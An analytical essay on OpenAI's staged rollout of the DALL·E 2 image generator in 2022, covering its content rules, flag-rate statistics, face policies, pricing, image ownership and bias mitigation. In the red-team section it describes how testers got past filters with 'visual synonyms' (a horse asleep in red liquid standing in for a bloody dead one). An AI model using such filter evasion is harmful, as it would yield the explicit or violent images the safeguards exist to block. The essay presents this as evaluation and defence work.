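# How OpenAI widened access to DALL·E 2, July–September 2022

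## DALL·E 2 and the rules of its research preview, April–June 2022

DALL·E 2 is an artificial intelligence system, made by the San Francisco company OpenAI, that produces pictures from written descriptions. A user types a phrase such as "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square" and gets back a handful of new images. The system can also edit an existing picture by replacing part of it with something the user describes, such as an apple in place of an orange, or make variations that keep the picture's subject and style but change the details. OpenAI announced an earlier DALL·E in January 2021, with images only 256 pixels wide. DALL·E 2, which a small group of people began using in April 2022, made images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and evaluators who compared the two systems preferred the newer one for photorealism 88.8% of the time.

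*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how DALL·E 2 works. The system relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a suitable caption have similar lists. A component called the prior takes the caption and predicts the list that CLIP would produce for a matching image. A decoder then draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels from that list, and two further models enlarge it to full size. To make a variation of a user's own picture, the system skips the prior, and the decoder draws from CLIP's list for that picture. Someone who uploads a photograph of a neighbour therefore supplies a face that the system could hardly have got from a caption, which matters for the rules on faces.

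OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to the public over about six months. In the research preview, which began in April 2022, people selected by OpenAI used the system without commercial rights while the company studied its risks. The beta began on 20 July 2022 and introduced credits, prices and commercial rights. It was open by invitation only until 28 September, and after that to anyone who signed up. This approach is called staged, iterative or phased deployment. A developer releases a system in steps, to more people or with fewer restrictions, and uses what it learns at each step to decide on the next. On its product page, *DALL·E 2*, OpenAI wrote that it added users slowly "as we learned more about the technology's capabilities and limitations" and gained confidence in its safety systems. The company was claiming that it widened access because of what it had learned. Judging that claim requires knowing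 who was using DALL·E 2 in the spring of 2022 and what OpenAI could have learned from them.

### Who had access

The number of people with access at the start depends on who is counted. In September, OpenAI (2022) put it at 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users", while Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) had given a figure of about 400 in April. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, the limit of 400 included 200 OpenAI employees, a few researchers, ten creatives and 165 "company friends", meaning board members, some Microsoft staff, and friends and family of employees. Excluding the employees leaves roughly 200 people, so the two figures may well describe the same group.

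OpenAI's later description lists artists first, but in the breakdown creatives had only ten of the 400 places. Most of the first users had a tie to the company, which was sensible for keeping the system under control but a poor way to learn what strangers would do with it. OpenAI said it limited the number of users so that staff could look through the generated images themselves and study possible misuse.

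On 18 May OpenAI began admitting people from its waitlist. Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company would add up to 1,000 users a week and hoped to go faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. By June the total was in the "low thousands", a spokeswoman told Platformer for *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. Each tester could make 50 requests a day, and OpenAI had just cut the number of images per request from ten to six to give more people access. Computing capacity, as well as caution, therefore limited the preview. OpenAI also told Platformer that it had not decided whether or how to make DALL·E more generally available, but it opened the beta in July.

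All of these users had to accept OpenAI's content policy, which governed what they could create, upload or share with DALL·E. The policy banned hate, harassment, violence, sex, nudity and images meant to deceive, and OpenAI asked users to avoid politics and politicians. Software enforced some of these rules by refusing prompts that contained blocked words such as "shooting".

### The red team and the system card

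In February 2022, before the preview began, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to act as a red team and look for harmful or faulty behaviour. Vox reported that one of their main suggestions was to begin with trusted users only, and OpenAI did so. By contrast, businesses were already using GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told Vox the year before that perhaps this order should change for future models. The change with DALL·E 2 is fairly good evidence that the company applied a lesson from GPT-3.

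The red team also affected the product. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) date the company's external red teaming of frontier models from DALL·E 2. They recall that testers got round the defences against sexual content with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like forbidden ones. This also worked for violence. A filter that blocks a request for a dead horse in a pool of blood may allow one for a horse asleep in a pool of red liquid. OpenAI strengthened its defences before deployment, according to Ahmad and colleagues, but still listed visual synonyms among the system's risks when the preview opened.

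OpenAI did not follow other advice from the red team. WIRED magazine spoke to roughly half of its members, and a number of them had recommended releasing DALL·E 2 without the ability to generate faces (Pradeep, 2022, *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing awfully racist images*). One member had tried eight times to generate images with phrases such as "a photo of an angry man", and all eight attempts returned men of colour. OpenAI let DALL·E 2 draw faces but asked users not to share the photorealistic ones. In *Playing with DALL·E 2*, an early tester mentioned taking down an image for this reason. The rule kept biased or deceptive faces out of public view as long as a few hundred chosen people cooperated, and it let OpenAI continue studying what the model did with faces. Removing faces would have kept such images from the public more safely, but OpenAI would have learned nothing about how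 the model handled them.

OpenAI set out the risks in a system card, a document in which a developer describes what may go wrong with a system and what it has done about it. Pamela Mishkin and four colleagues at OpenAI wrote this one, *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations*, in April 2022. Fawzi, in *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter issue from the same month, went through its six main headings:

- Explicit content, including what slips past the filters through visual synonyms.
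- Bias and representation. The model showed mostly women as nurses and mostly men as chief executives, drew too many white people, and fell back on Western customs when asked for a wedding or a restaurant.
- Harassment, bullying and exploitation, since realistic edits to a photograph had become much quicker and easier than in Photoshop.
- Disinformation. TOPBOTS, in a longer account of the card, gives the example of a burning building that never burned.
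- Economic effects on designers, photographers, models and artists.
- Copyright and trademarks, because the model could reproduce logos and protected characters.

The system card also described some less obvious problems. Filters can cause harm if they block prompts from some groups, such as disabled people, more often than those from others. A small preview favours the people who are given access. The red team was a narrow group, mostly highly educated people from English-speaking Western countries.

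In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew criticized the card for containing almost nothing on the danger that others would copy the system without its safeguards. The criticism is slightly overstated, since Vox quotes a passage in which OpenAI conceded that the preview's "demonstration of the potential of this technology could motivate various actors" to invest in similar tools. But the passage offered no plan to address the risk, and nothing in the preview's design could have addressed it, because limits on who uses DALL·E 2 do not bind anyone who builds a rival.

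Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, explained to Vox why the company released DALL·E 2 despite its many known faults. He said that much can't be predicted, so it is "valuable to get in contact with reality". He also said that some researchers at the company wanted DALL·E 2 out because they saw others catching up. So from the first month OpenAI had two reasons to widen access, learning and competition, and an outsider can't tell from the growth in access alone which was at work.

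Ramesh and colleagues wrote in their paper that the risks of a model like DALL·E 2 depend on the particular deployment, including the safeguards in place and who will have access. If so, a risk assessment for a few hundred trusted users does not carry over to a million strangers, and each expansion of access needs its own evidence.

### The flag rate in May

In the announcement of 18 May, which gave the first figures, Jang wrote that users had created over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts involved.

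Multiplying the two gives the rate of confirmed violations:

0.0005 × 0.30 = 0.00015

That is fewer than about 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared. The technology site The Decoder, in *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant*, mistakenly applied this rate to all 3 million images, not just those downloaded or shared, and concluded that 450 broke the rules. It repeated the figure a month later.

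OpenAI's percentage refers only to images that somebody downloaded or shared, so 3 million is the wrong number to multiply it by, though the arithmetic is correct. The company did not publish how many images were downloaded or shared. If users kept one image in ten, which seems possible when each request returned ten, the base would be 300,000 images and there would be fewer than 45 confirmed violations. The true figure could be anywhere up to about 450, and it would still cover only the images that people kept.

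A larger problem is that the statistic omits violating images that their makers viewed but left on the site, as well as shared images that broke the rules without setting off OpenAI's detection. The 30% figure measures how often flags were right (some 70% were false alarms), but not how many violations went unflagged. To estimate those, OpenAI would have needed people to check a random sample of unflagged images. It may have done so, since it had limited the preview partly to make human review possible, but it reported no such result in May. The number of violations among the 3 million images could therefore be well above or well below 450.

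Nearly all of these images must have come from the first group of users, because the intake of 1,000 a week was only starting on 18 May. If that group numbered 400, they had made some 7,500 images each. They were employees, friends of the company and a few invited outsiders, who knew that OpenAI was watching and that they could lose access few others had. A low flag rate among them is some evidence that ordinary requests rarely produced something foul by accident, but very little evidence about what people would do if they set out to misuse the system. It was probably enough to justify the modest step OpenAI took that day, which was to admit 1,000 more people a week under the same rules and monitoring.

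### The exchange of rules on faces, 21 June

Five weeks later OpenAI changed what users could do with faces. It told them in an email on Tuesday 21 June, which Vice quoted, and the same text heads *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One permission came in, together with two prohibitions:

| | Until 21 June 2022 | From 21 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing photorealistic faces made by DALL·E | OpenAI asked users not to | Allowed, including on social media |
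| Uploading a picture that contains a realistic face | Allowed with the person's permission | DALL·E rejects the upload |
| Asking for the likeness of a public figure | DALL·E rejected only prominent political figures | DALL·E rejects all public figures, including celebrities |

Testers had been generating faces with DALL·E 2 since April. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had no reason to ask them not to share the results. Some reports, including The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022), wrongly said that OpenAI had previously blocked testers from generating faces.

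OpenAI said it could allow sharing because the two new measures would reduce the risk that people used DALL·E to make deceptive content. This reasoning makes sense, since a photorealistic face does the most damage when it belongs to a real person. The measures closed the two main ways to generate a real person's face, which were to name someone who appeared often in the training data or to upload a photograph. The faces that users could still generate were mostly of people who do not exist. But as The Decoder pointed out, an image of an invented child in an invented war zone can also mislead people, and OpenAI had only its general rule against deception for such cases.

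The decision to lift the restriction on sharing faces fits less well with what OpenAI had written in May. Jang had then explained that the company asked users not to share faces because DALL·E had inherited biases from its training data. Jang had also called the practice effective in limiting harm and said that OpenAI planned to continue it "in the current phase", which was still running on 21 June. Neither of the new measures addresses bias. A filter that stops users from making images of a film star, for example, does not change which faces the model draws for "an angry man". OpenAI did introduce a technique for more diverse images of people, but only in July. When it lifted the restriction, it cited progress on a different problem and did not say what had become of its concern about bias.

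OpenAI also did not publish any test of the new filters or define a public figure. A forum user immediately asked about Napoleon, Elvis and the Mona Lisa. Another objected that pictures of people have many harmless uses and that abuse depends on intent and context. The ban on face uploads applied regardless of either. Until that day, the rules had allowed people to edit self-portraits and photographs of friends who had agreed to it. The ban stayed in place until September. In the meantime, OpenAI could count rejected face uploads but could no longer observe how people would have used them.

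## The July beta: a million invitations, paid credits and commercial rights

On 20 July 2022, a month after it stopped users from uploading faces, OpenAI moved DALL·E 2 from the research preview to the beta. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that the company would invite a million people from its waitlist, charge for use beyond a free allowance, and let users sell their images. It could have made these changes separately, for instance by charging the existing testers first, or by admitting more people while still forbidding sales. Making them together was quicker, but it made their effects harder to tell apart. If misuse rose in August, the cause might be the new users or the new chance to make money.

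### A million invitations

OpenAI planned to send a million invitations "over the coming weeks", which would have taken about 19 years at the May rate of 1,000 people a week.

The jump was probably smaller than this comparison suggests. ETCentric's *Legal Questions Loom as OpenAI Widens Access to DALL-E* (2022), citing the news site TechCrunch, put the number of users just before the beta at over 100,000, and PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available in Beta* gave a similar figure. Admitting 1,000 people a week for nine weeks would have added only 9,000. If the figure is right, OpenAI had dropped the May limit some time before the beta, and the million invitations multiplied its users by about ten, not by a hundred or more. That would make the step easier to defend, because 100,000 users must have included many with no tie to the company. But OpenAI's July announcements gave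 no flag rate for this larger group, which would have been much better evidence about such users than the May figure.

OpenAI had passed one million users by the end of August, six weeks after the beta began. The figure comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E Introducing Outpainting*, about a feature that extends a picture beyond its borders, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's DALL·E 2 Gets New Outpainting Feature* is dated 31 August. Starting from 100,000, OpenAI must have added about 150,000 people a week, or 150 times the May limit.

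If a million users each spent their 50 free credits for the first month on new images, at four images a credit, they would make 200 million images, compared with 3 million in total by 18 May. If people kept one image in ten and OpenAI's systems flagged those at the May ceiling of 0.05%, its reviewers would have 10,000 flags to check. On the same assumptions, the first 3 million images would have produced 150 flags.

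Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, expected deeply troubling examples of misuse sooner or later. "People are going to find ways around the rules," he said in *Surreal or too real?*, an NPR report on Michigan Public. Joanne Jang, DALL·E's product manager, conceded in the same report that there were "a lot of unknown unknowns". Sending invitations over several weeks was a sensible precaution, since OpenAI could slow down if its reviewers fell behind, but the company did not say how much misuse would make it do so.

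### The price of a request

Each user received 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in every month after that. A further 115 credits cost $15, which works out as follows:

- One request: $15 ÷ 115 = about 13 cents.
- One new image, at four to a request: about 3.3 cents.
- One edit or variation, at three to a request: about 4.3 cents.

Unused free credits expired at the end of the month and paid ones after a year, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Introduces a New Credit System for DALL-E*. The credit system greatly reduced free use for people who had been in the preview. They had been allowed 50 requests a day, or 1,500 in a 30-day month. Continuing at that pace after the first month would require 13 packs of credits, costing $195 a month. OpenAI thanked the testers with 100 credits, enough for two days at their old allowance.

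Whether the price was high depended on what people compared it with. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Is Opening DALL·E 2* argued that the cost per attempt was the wrong measure, because most attempts fail. Its author had needed about 20 requests to get one cover picture from another generator, and guessed that 115 credits, which cost $15, would yield five to ten decent images. That works out to $1.50 to $3 each. The Decoder called the images "almost free", because even if one good illustration took all 115 requests, $15 was little compared with a professional's fee. Both are right about different users. A magazine that would otherwise hire an illustrator saves money at either price, while a hobbyist who likes to experiment has to pay for something that used to be free.

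OpenAI said that artists who needed financial help could apply for subsidized access. At launch, this was only a form for registering interest, which listed no discount, budget or test of need. The company also said it might try other ways of charging as it learned more.

Charging seems to have mattered more to the expansion than OpenAI indicated when it announced the beta. In a timeline published in September, the company described the July beta as coming "with pricing, which enabled onboarding over 1 million users". This suggests an explanation for the beta's scale that is separate from safety lessons, namely that users had begun to pay for the computing. It also fits with the rationing of requests during the preview. The Algorithmic Bridge similarly noted that credits track the use of computer chips, OpenAI's main cost, more closely than a flat subscription would. A price per request also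 discourages people from trying hundreds of phrasings to get past a filter, although OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

### Permission to sell, and who owned the images

During the preview OpenAI had forbidden users to "license, sell, trade, or otherwise transact" their images, as SuperRare's *AI alchemy* reported. From 20 July users could reprint, sell and merchandise their images, including those made during the preview. OpenAI explained that users were planning children's books, newsletters, game characters and film storyboards. These plans are evidence of demand, but OpenAI offered no evidence about the risk of allowing commercial use.

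Some people took the announcement to mean that users now owned their pictures. The Algorithmic Bridge wrote of "full ownership". The terms of use were quite different, as the law academic Andrés Guadamuz showed by quoting them at length on his blog, TechnoLlama:

- OpenAI owned every generated image, and users signed over whatever rights they might have in it.
- Users received the exclusive right to reproduce and display their images, and could use them for any legal purpose, including business.
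- OpenAI undertook not to resell a user's images or assert copyright in them against the user.
- Users who broke the terms or the content policy lost their rights, normally after written notice and a chance to fix the problem.
- Other people might generate similar or even identical images, and a user had no claim over those.

A company spokesperson told VentureBeat, for its article *Who owns DALL-E images?*, that OpenAI kept ownership "primarily so that we can better enforce our content policy". This reasoning has some merit, since an author with DALL·E pictures in a printed book has more to lose from breaking the rules than someone playing with the system for an evening. But the threat of losing a licence works only on people who want to keep using their images openly, and a person spreading a fake photograph under a false name would hardly notice the loss. Jim Flynn, a lawyer at Epstein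 Becker and Green, told VentureBeat that the arrangement was "a little give with one hand, take away with the other", and he would not have advised an advertising agency to build a campaign on it.

OpenAI still owned DALL·E 2 images in late September, according to Quartz's *DALL-E now allows anyone to cash in on AI art*. By 3 November, the date of the terms that Browne Jacobson's *AI generated designs on retail products* (2022) describes, it was assigning its rights in the images to users who followed the rules.

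### Copyright in the images

None of these terms could give a user copyright, which comes from the law and applies against everyone. OpenAI was only promising what it would do itself. Guadamuz noticed that OpenAI had based its claim to the images on contract and avoided claiming copyright in them, probably because most lawyers thought there was none to claim. A reader of the blog pointed out that this approach was weak because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. OpenAI's terms therefore did not bind someone who merely copied a DALL·E picture from a website.

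American lawyers mostly expected that images made from a prompt alone would belong to nobody. WIRED's *Who Will Own the Art of the Future?* (2022) called such pictures "likely not copyrightable at all", but described a stronger case for some made by editing an uploaded image, where the user makes more of the choices. Ellison concluded in *Who Owns DALL-E Images?* that users could sell their images but could not stop others from selling them too. Ellison also warned that OpenAI might let a shop print a user's picture on cheap T-shirts, though this is hard to reconcile with the company's promise not to resell. Users were in a better position in Britain, where the law recognizes copyright in computer-generated works and gives it to whoever made the necessary arrangements. Guadamuz thought this was the person who wrote the prompt.

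The US position has since become firmer. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in a report that prompts alone, with the tools then available, do not give people enough control to make them authors of the output. It said copyright could still protect what people add themselves, for example by arranging or altering the output. Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal to register a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler attributed entirely to a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

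Lawyers disagree about the effect of that refusal. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* suggests that it in effect applies the rule nationwide. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes more cautiously that the Court can still take up human authorship in a later case. The second reading is better, because the Supreme Court does not rule on the merits of a case it declines to hear. Thaler had also named the machine as the author, giving up the argument that a human user might qualify. There is therefore no clear ruling for the typical DALL·E user, who writes a prompt, rejects many pictures and retouches one. Copyright may protect the retouching but probably not the underlying picture.

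A seller also had to worry about other people's copyright. OpenAI had trained the system on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and Fordham IPLJ's *The DALL-E Dilemma* (2022) reported that legal scholars feared mass infringement if people used the results commercially. The usual defence is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, but in 2022 no court had applied it to an image generator. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Wild West’ of Generative AI Poses Novel Copyright Questions* (2022), Mark Lemley of Stanford said that a picture close enough to an artist's work could support a claim. OpenAI said only that it would evaluate approaches, which might include filtering, relying on fair use, or working with rights holders.

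OpenAI did have evidence on one narrow part of the problem, outright copying. In a technical post on DALL·E 2's training data, it described giving an earlier model 50,000 captions from the model's own training set and comparing each result with the original picture. A few hundred were true duplicates, mostly simple graphics that appeared in the data many times in slightly different versions. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and trained a new model. When it repeated the test, it found no copies. This is reassuring for commercial users, but the test doesn't cover pictures that borrow a protected character or a logo without duplicating any one image, which the system card had listed among the risks in April.

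Granting commercial rights was the hardest of the three July decisions to reverse. OpenAI could change its prices or stop sending invitations within a day, but it could not recall a children's book already published with DALL·E 2 illustrations.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI's safety case for the beta was a list of measures it described as "based on learnings from the research preview". One of them, removing the most explicit images from the training data, can't have been based on the preview, because OpenAI did it before training the model that preview users tried.

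According to the technical post, OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to recognize violent and sexual pictures. It began with a few hundred examples of each kind and had people label the difficult cases. It then set the classifiers to remove anything doubtful, reasoning that a model can learn new material later but can't easily forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless.

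To check the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended, but it also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew mostly men and the filtered one drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized settings more often and that the classifiers might have biases of their own. It counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. That made "woman" about 9% rarer relative to "man" (0.86 ÷ 0.94 = 0.915).

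OpenAI corrected this by reweighting, which means making some of the remaining images count for more in training. Its own illustration uses cats and dogs. If a dataset has equal numbers of each and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, cats will outnumber dogs two to one. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and weighted each image by the ratio of the two probabilities:

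weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. It resembles the kind of picture that the filters had thinned out, so it stands in for the missing ones. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original levels. (OpenAI's post swaps the two words' figures at one point, so it isn't clear which ended slightly up and which slightly down.)

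Reweighting is the best-documented safety work behind the beta. OpenAI stated the problem, measured it, and measured it again after the fix. But reweighting only restored the balance of the unfiltered data, in which chief executives were already mostly men. OpenAI relied on a different technique to address that bias.

### The diversity technique

On 18 July, two days before the beta, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E produce images of people that "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

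Without the starting figure, the number 12 is hard to interpret. It would fit a rise from 1% of answers to 12%, which would leave most users seeing no diversity, or a rise from 8% to 96%, which would nearly solve the problem as OpenAI measured it. If the ratio compares two percentages, it shows only that the old system did very badly, since at most one answer in twelve can have been favourable. OpenAI did not publish the number of users, the prompts, or what counted as diverse. The result also concerns what people said about the pictures, but DesignTAXI's *DALL-E AI Art Tool Opens For First Million On Waitlist* reported that the system had become 12 times more likely to generate diverse people.

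OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users found out almost immediately. On the day of the announcement, Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL·E the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". It returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian" (Offert and Phan, *A Sign That Spells*, 2022). Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts, where the model rendered them as the text of the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, including a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to the magazine that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

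Offert and Phan objected that OpenAI had altered users' prompts and left the model unchanged. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster". They are right that the model stayed the same, but a user who asks for a picture of a firefighter still gets a more varied set of people, and OpenAI could apply the change at once without training a new model. The more serious weakness is that the bias remains in images that the added words don't affect. A prompt for an empty restaurant describes no person, so the technique would do nothing about the Western settings that the system card had noted.

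OpenAI was also wrong to change people's prompts secretly. In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user called it immoral to do this without consent and asked for a better dataset instead. Another linked to pictures from the prompt "Mario as a real Italian man", in which the system had apparently overridden a stated ethnicity, though the first user thought it a poor example. OpenAI could have avoided the secrecy by showing people the altered prompt or letting them switch the feature off, and either would have made such errors easier to spot and report. Google had a worse version of the problem in early 2024, when its Gemini tool drew racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War, as Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* recounts.

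Of the measures on OpenAI's list, the diversity technique has the clearest connection to the preview. The company had known about the bias since before April, but it said that biased images flagged by early users helped it design and evaluate the fix. The other measures have weaker links to the preview. OpenAI had been improving its text filters during that period, as Jang reported in May, but it published no error rates for them. The ban on face uploads also dated from the preview, though the company cited no incident that prompted it. Monitoring had been in place from the start.

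The timing also weakens the claim that these lessons led to the beta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written in a blog post at the April launch that a product would "hopefully" follow that summer. When the invitations began going out, the diversity technique had been in public use for two days, too short for OpenAI to learn much from how it worked in practice.

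## Allowing uploads of real people's faces, September 2022

On 19 September 2022, OpenAI emailed DALL·E's users, by then more than a million people, to say they could now upload and edit photographs containing faces. DALL·E had rejected such photographs since 21 June. Users could now submit a portrait and get variations of it, or erase the hair and describe a different cut.

*Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (Nono.MA, 2022) reproduced the email. OpenAI wrote that many users missed trying out clothes and hairstyles on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E to help patients picture their results, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. The company said it could now support these uses "while minimizing the potential of harm from deepfakes" (realistic fake pictures of real people). It had made its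 filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, worked on reducing false flags, and developed new techniques to detect and respond to misuse. The content policy still required users to have the rights to a picture and the consent of anyone in it.

### A restored feature

Some coverage implied that DALL·E 2 was handling realistic faces for the first time. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* said that OpenAI had until then barred users from producing them, an error some reports had already made in June. Creative Bloq correctly reported that OpenAI was restoring a feature it had removed. The ban had lasted 90 days, longer than testers had had the feature before it.

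For most users, though, permission to upload faces was new. DALL·E had only a few thousand users when the ban began, so well under 1% of the people who received the email could ever have uploaded a face with OpenAI's permission. The company must have learned most of what it knew about how people use face uploads from that small group.

In July, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* had listed the rejection of realistic faces among the improvements that gave the company confidence to invite more users. Two months later, OpenAI had invited the other million and dropped the ban. These decisions may be consistent, since something better may have replaced the ban. But the replacement had to work for a user base hundreds of times larger than the one that last had face uploads.

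### What each safeguard could check

The ban depended on whether a picture contained a realistic face, which software can detect. The content filters also relied on detectable features, and could check for nudity, blood or a politician's name. According to OpenAI's product page, DALL·E refused to generate an image if the filters found a likely violation in the prompt or the uploaded picture.

The new detection and response techniques are harder to assess because OpenAI did not describe them. They may have tracked behaviour over time, such as an account repeatedly triggering the filters.

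A picture alone does not show whether an upload follows the rules on consent and rights. It does not show whether the person in it agreed to the upload, or who took the photograph, which usually determines who owns the copyright.

When a user uploads a selfie and asks for shorter hair, the user took the picture and consents to the edit, and the image contains nothing the filters should block. The ban had blocked such requests, so lifting it helped these users and harmed nobody. (A user who uploads a studio portrait might lack the rights, since the photographer often keeps the copyright, but DALL·E would accept it anyway.) The main remaining risk is that the filters flag the photo by mistake. The surgeon's patients probably faced more of that risk than anyone, because a photograph of a wound or a bare chest looks a lot like the images the filters are meant to block.

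Suppose a user copies a colleague's picture from social media and replaces the plain wall behind her with a crowded bar, on a day when she has called in sick. The picture passes the filters because it contains no sex, politics or violence. The user has broken the consent rule and probably the rights rule, but a monitoring system can't detect a pattern from a single upload. OpenAI would most likely find out only if the colleague saw the picture, worked out where it came from and complained.

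A more accurate filter would not solve this. The colleague could upload the same photograph herself with the same prompt, as a joke, and be within the rules. A filter that checks only the photograph and the prompt has to accept both requests or reject both. OpenAI conceded something close to this in March 2025, when it launched an image generator inside GPT-4o. It wrote in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that users might bully someone in ways that would "only be apparent to the intended recipient". The concern can't have been new, since the DALL·E 2 system card had listed harassment and bullying in April 2022.

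### Enforcement and evidence

Critics immediately questioned whether OpenAI could enforce its consent rule. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's image generator DALL-E can now edit human faces* called the rule "essentially impossible to proactively enforce" given how OpenAI then provided access. Evgen Verzun, a cybersecurity expert, told Verdict that it would be "difficult to manage". When a reviewer at the technology site Beebom tried the system, DALL·E refused prompts that named celebrities, but the reviewer found nothing to stop a user from uploading a photograph of someone who hadn't agreed. This was a quick test by one person, and the celebrity names tested the filter on prompts, not the handling of uploads. The conclusion is probably still right, because OpenAI never claimed to check consent. It wrote only that its content policy "still prevents" such uploads, although a policy by itself can only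 forbid them.

Users had also found ways around the ban while it was in place, according to Creative Bloq, and Verzun expected misuse partly for that reason. If determined people were uploading faces anyway, the ban mostly stopped people who followed the rules, and lifting it removed less protection than it seemed to. But faces are among the easier things for software to detect in a photograph, so people who could hide one from DALL·E might well get past filters for things that are harder to detect. OpenAI's email did not address the evasion or the difficulty of enforcing consent, and the company did not immediately respond when Gizmodo Australia asked it to clarify the new policy.

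OpenAI published no error rate for the improved filters and no count of incidents involving faces. Nine days later, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022) repeated the claims about filters and detection in almost the same words, again without figures.

OpenAI said that it had made the filters more robust while also working to reduce false flags. Figures would have been especially useful for this claim. A filter set to block images at a lower level of suspicion catches more bad images, but it also blocks more good ones. Only a better filter can improve on both, and showing that improvement requires the share of bad images caught and the share of good images blocked, each measured before and after the change.

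In 2025, OpenAI published error rates for GPT-4o's image safeguards. On requests adapted from the attacks of human testers, the automatic blocks let an unsafe image through in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, unsafe images fell to 2.9% but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Nobody outside OpenAI could assess this tradeoff for DALL·E 2 in September 2022.

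The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* cited OpenAI's May 2022 assessment as a sign that few people had attempted misuse. The assessment is relevant because it dates from a time when users could upload faces. But it counted images that OpenAI's systems flagged, and those systems probably would not have flagged the image of the colleague in the bar.

Some anecdotal outside evidence supports OpenAI's claims about its filters and its response to misuse, at least for sexual images, the most notorious kind of deepfake. Casper and colleagues, writing after OpenAI had ended the waitlist, knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive content out of DALL·E 2. They had seen posts by Reddit users who tried to make pornography with crafty prompts, failed, and often lost their accounts. This account comes from critics who thought OpenAI had acted irresponsibly in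 other ways. It is weak evidence about consent, since an unwanted picture that offends only one person would be unlikely to turn up in such posts.

### Alternatives to lifting the ban

OpenAI could have kept the ban. Software could enforce it, though imperfectly, and it protected people who had never heard of DALL·E. But it also stopped people from editing selfies and family photographs, and most of those edits were presumably harmless. Joanne Jang, the product manager in 2022, made a general argument against such bans in 2025, when she led work on model behaviour at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, she wrote that broad restrictions always feel safest, but that developers rarely consider the good uses they prevent. This is a fair point about selfies, but it is weaker when one person enjoys the edit and another suffers from it.

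OpenAI could also have verified identity, for example by comparing the uploaded face with a live picture of the account holder. This would have distinguished the colleague's own joke from the stranger's upload, because it uses information from outside the photograph. But OpenAI would have had to collect face scans from many users. It would also have needed a separate way for relatives, patients and actors to consent, since a check on the account holder covers only self-portraits. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a system of this type that the company later built for its video app Sora, which let people register their own likeness and decide who could use it.

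OpenAI could instead have admitted only selected professions, starting with the surgeons and filmmakers it had cited. These professionals often collect signed consent already, and they could lose a licence or a contract if they misuse the tool. A small group would also have let staff review the uploads, as they had reviewed images in the preview. Casper and colleagues argue for such limits on who can use powerful models. But OpenAI would have had to vet applicants, and users who wanted to try on a hairstyle would have had no access.

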